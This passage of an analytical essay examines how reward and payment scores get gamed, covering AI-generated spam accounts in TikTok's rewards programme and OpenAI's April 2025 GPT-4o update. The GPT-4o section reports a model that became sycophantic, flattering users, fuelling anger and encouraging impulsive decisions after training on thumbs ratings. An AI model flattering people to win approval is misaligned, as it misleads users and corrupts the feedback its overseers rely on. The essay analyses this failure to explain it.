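The investigation also doesn't report how much TikTok paid these accounts. In Latin Post's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* (2026), an analyst estimates typical payments at $0.30 to $0.80 per 1,000 views. At those rates, 89 million views would bring in about $27,000 to $71,000, or roughly $50 to $130 per account. These figures are probably too high, because accounts earn nothing for views from before they joined the programme or for videos under a minute. A few accounts could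 still have earned far more than the average, and selling an account may have brought in more than its payments did. Sherwood News relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of 91 other accounts, whose AI-generated videos, many containing falsehoods about Donald Trump, drew more than 108 million views. The Journal put their potential earnings from the programme at up to about $10,000.

Automation makes it easy to post in bulk. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* collected 43,798 AI-generated items that 354 TikTok accounts uploaded in about a month, roughly four a day per account. TikTok had said that its 2024 formula would stop favouring accounts with an excessive number of videos. But it still pays for every qualifying video, so many low-effort videos can together earn more than a few good ones. The upload figures alone don't show how many of these accounts belonged to the rewards programme.

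TikTok's rules already forbid misleading AI-generated videos about matters of public importance and bar offending accounts from the programme. Maldita.es concludes that TikTok either missed the accounts or chose not to act. According to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, TikTok has announced tests of better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI spam about politics, money and medicine. Better detection would remove accounts without changing what the payment formula rewards.

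Creators' complaints about falling pay don't show that anybody gamed the score. Latin Post describes forum posts by people whose monthly income fell within weeks from $8,000–$12,000 to a small fraction of that, and by others who earned as little as $0.01 per 1,000 views. Some say that TikTok removed them from the programme or disqualified their videos as low-quality without a clear explanation. TikTok may have disqualified honest creators while trying to catch spammers, or it may have changed the formula or earned less from advertising. The Blog Herald interprets the 2024 rules as an attempt to reduce the number of videos sharing the money. TikTok shows creators the RPM of each video, but they can't easily tell from that number alone why it fell.

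### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail about training. OpenAI rates each response with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. A new response generated during training has no such rating, so OpenAI presumably fitted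 a model to past ratings, although OpenAI doesn't say so in either account.

OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. Training on such feedback can make flattery more common even if every user rates honestly.

Neither account discloses how OpenAI combined the signals. The second mentions their "relative weighting", which suggests a weighted sum, but gives no weights or formula.

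Multiplying the signals might not have helped. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. In a weighted sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.66. The flattering reply scores higher if the weights are equal (0.70 to 0.65) or if the two scores are multiplied (0.48 to 0.40). Giving no reward to replies below 0.7 on the primary signal would have kept the honest reply ahead, but only because the primary signal in this example ranks the two replies correctly.

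OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from users.

A model that won approval through flattery would do well both in training with the new reward and in the trial with users, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. For a similar reason, the damage in rubric experiments looks smaller than it is when it is measured by a judge related to the training judge. The expert testers were a more independent check, and they noticed something that did not show up in the ratings.

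OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when its metrics were good. It also planned an optional early trial for users and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be closer to what users need than an immediate thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy and takes longer to measure.

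It is unclear from the accounts how much the thumbs signal contributed to the increase in sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Training the same model with and without the thumbs signal could isolate the signal's effect, but neither account reports such a comparison or gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

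### What such reports can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. It can also show how the failure happened, though with varying certainty. The trade in American TikTok accounts is good evidence that people game the location factor, because buyers would be unlikely to keep paying a premium if location didn't affect earnings. OpenAI could see its own training signals, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is still a judgement about several changes made at once. The founder's admission is strong evidence of farming on Kaito, but there is little evidence for any particular trick.

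Case reports can't show how often scores fail, because failures attract more attention than schemes that work. Suppose 10 out of 100 payment schemes fail badly, and journalists report on eight of those and only two of the other 90. Then 80 per cent of the schemes in the news have failed, compared with 10 per cent of all schemes. Case reports can also understate failure, since the most successful gaming may look like good work and never reach the news. Counting more bad accounts doesn't solve either problem. Maldita.es found 550 on TikTok, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many accounts earn rewards and how many of them an equally thorough search would flag.

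We also can't tell from these cases what multiplication itself contributed. Kaito and OpenAI did not disclose enough about how they combined their scores. TikTok's payment grows with both views and RPM, but a fixed bonus for videos from rich countries would also give people a reason to fake their location. Multiplication should tempt creators with many viewers more than those with few, whereas a fixed bonus per video would be worth the same to both. TikTok could test this by comparing how often it catches large and small accounts faking their location, as long as it checks both equally carefully. Even then, creators with large accounts may be better at finding tricks, so a convincing test would have to assign the two payment rules at random.
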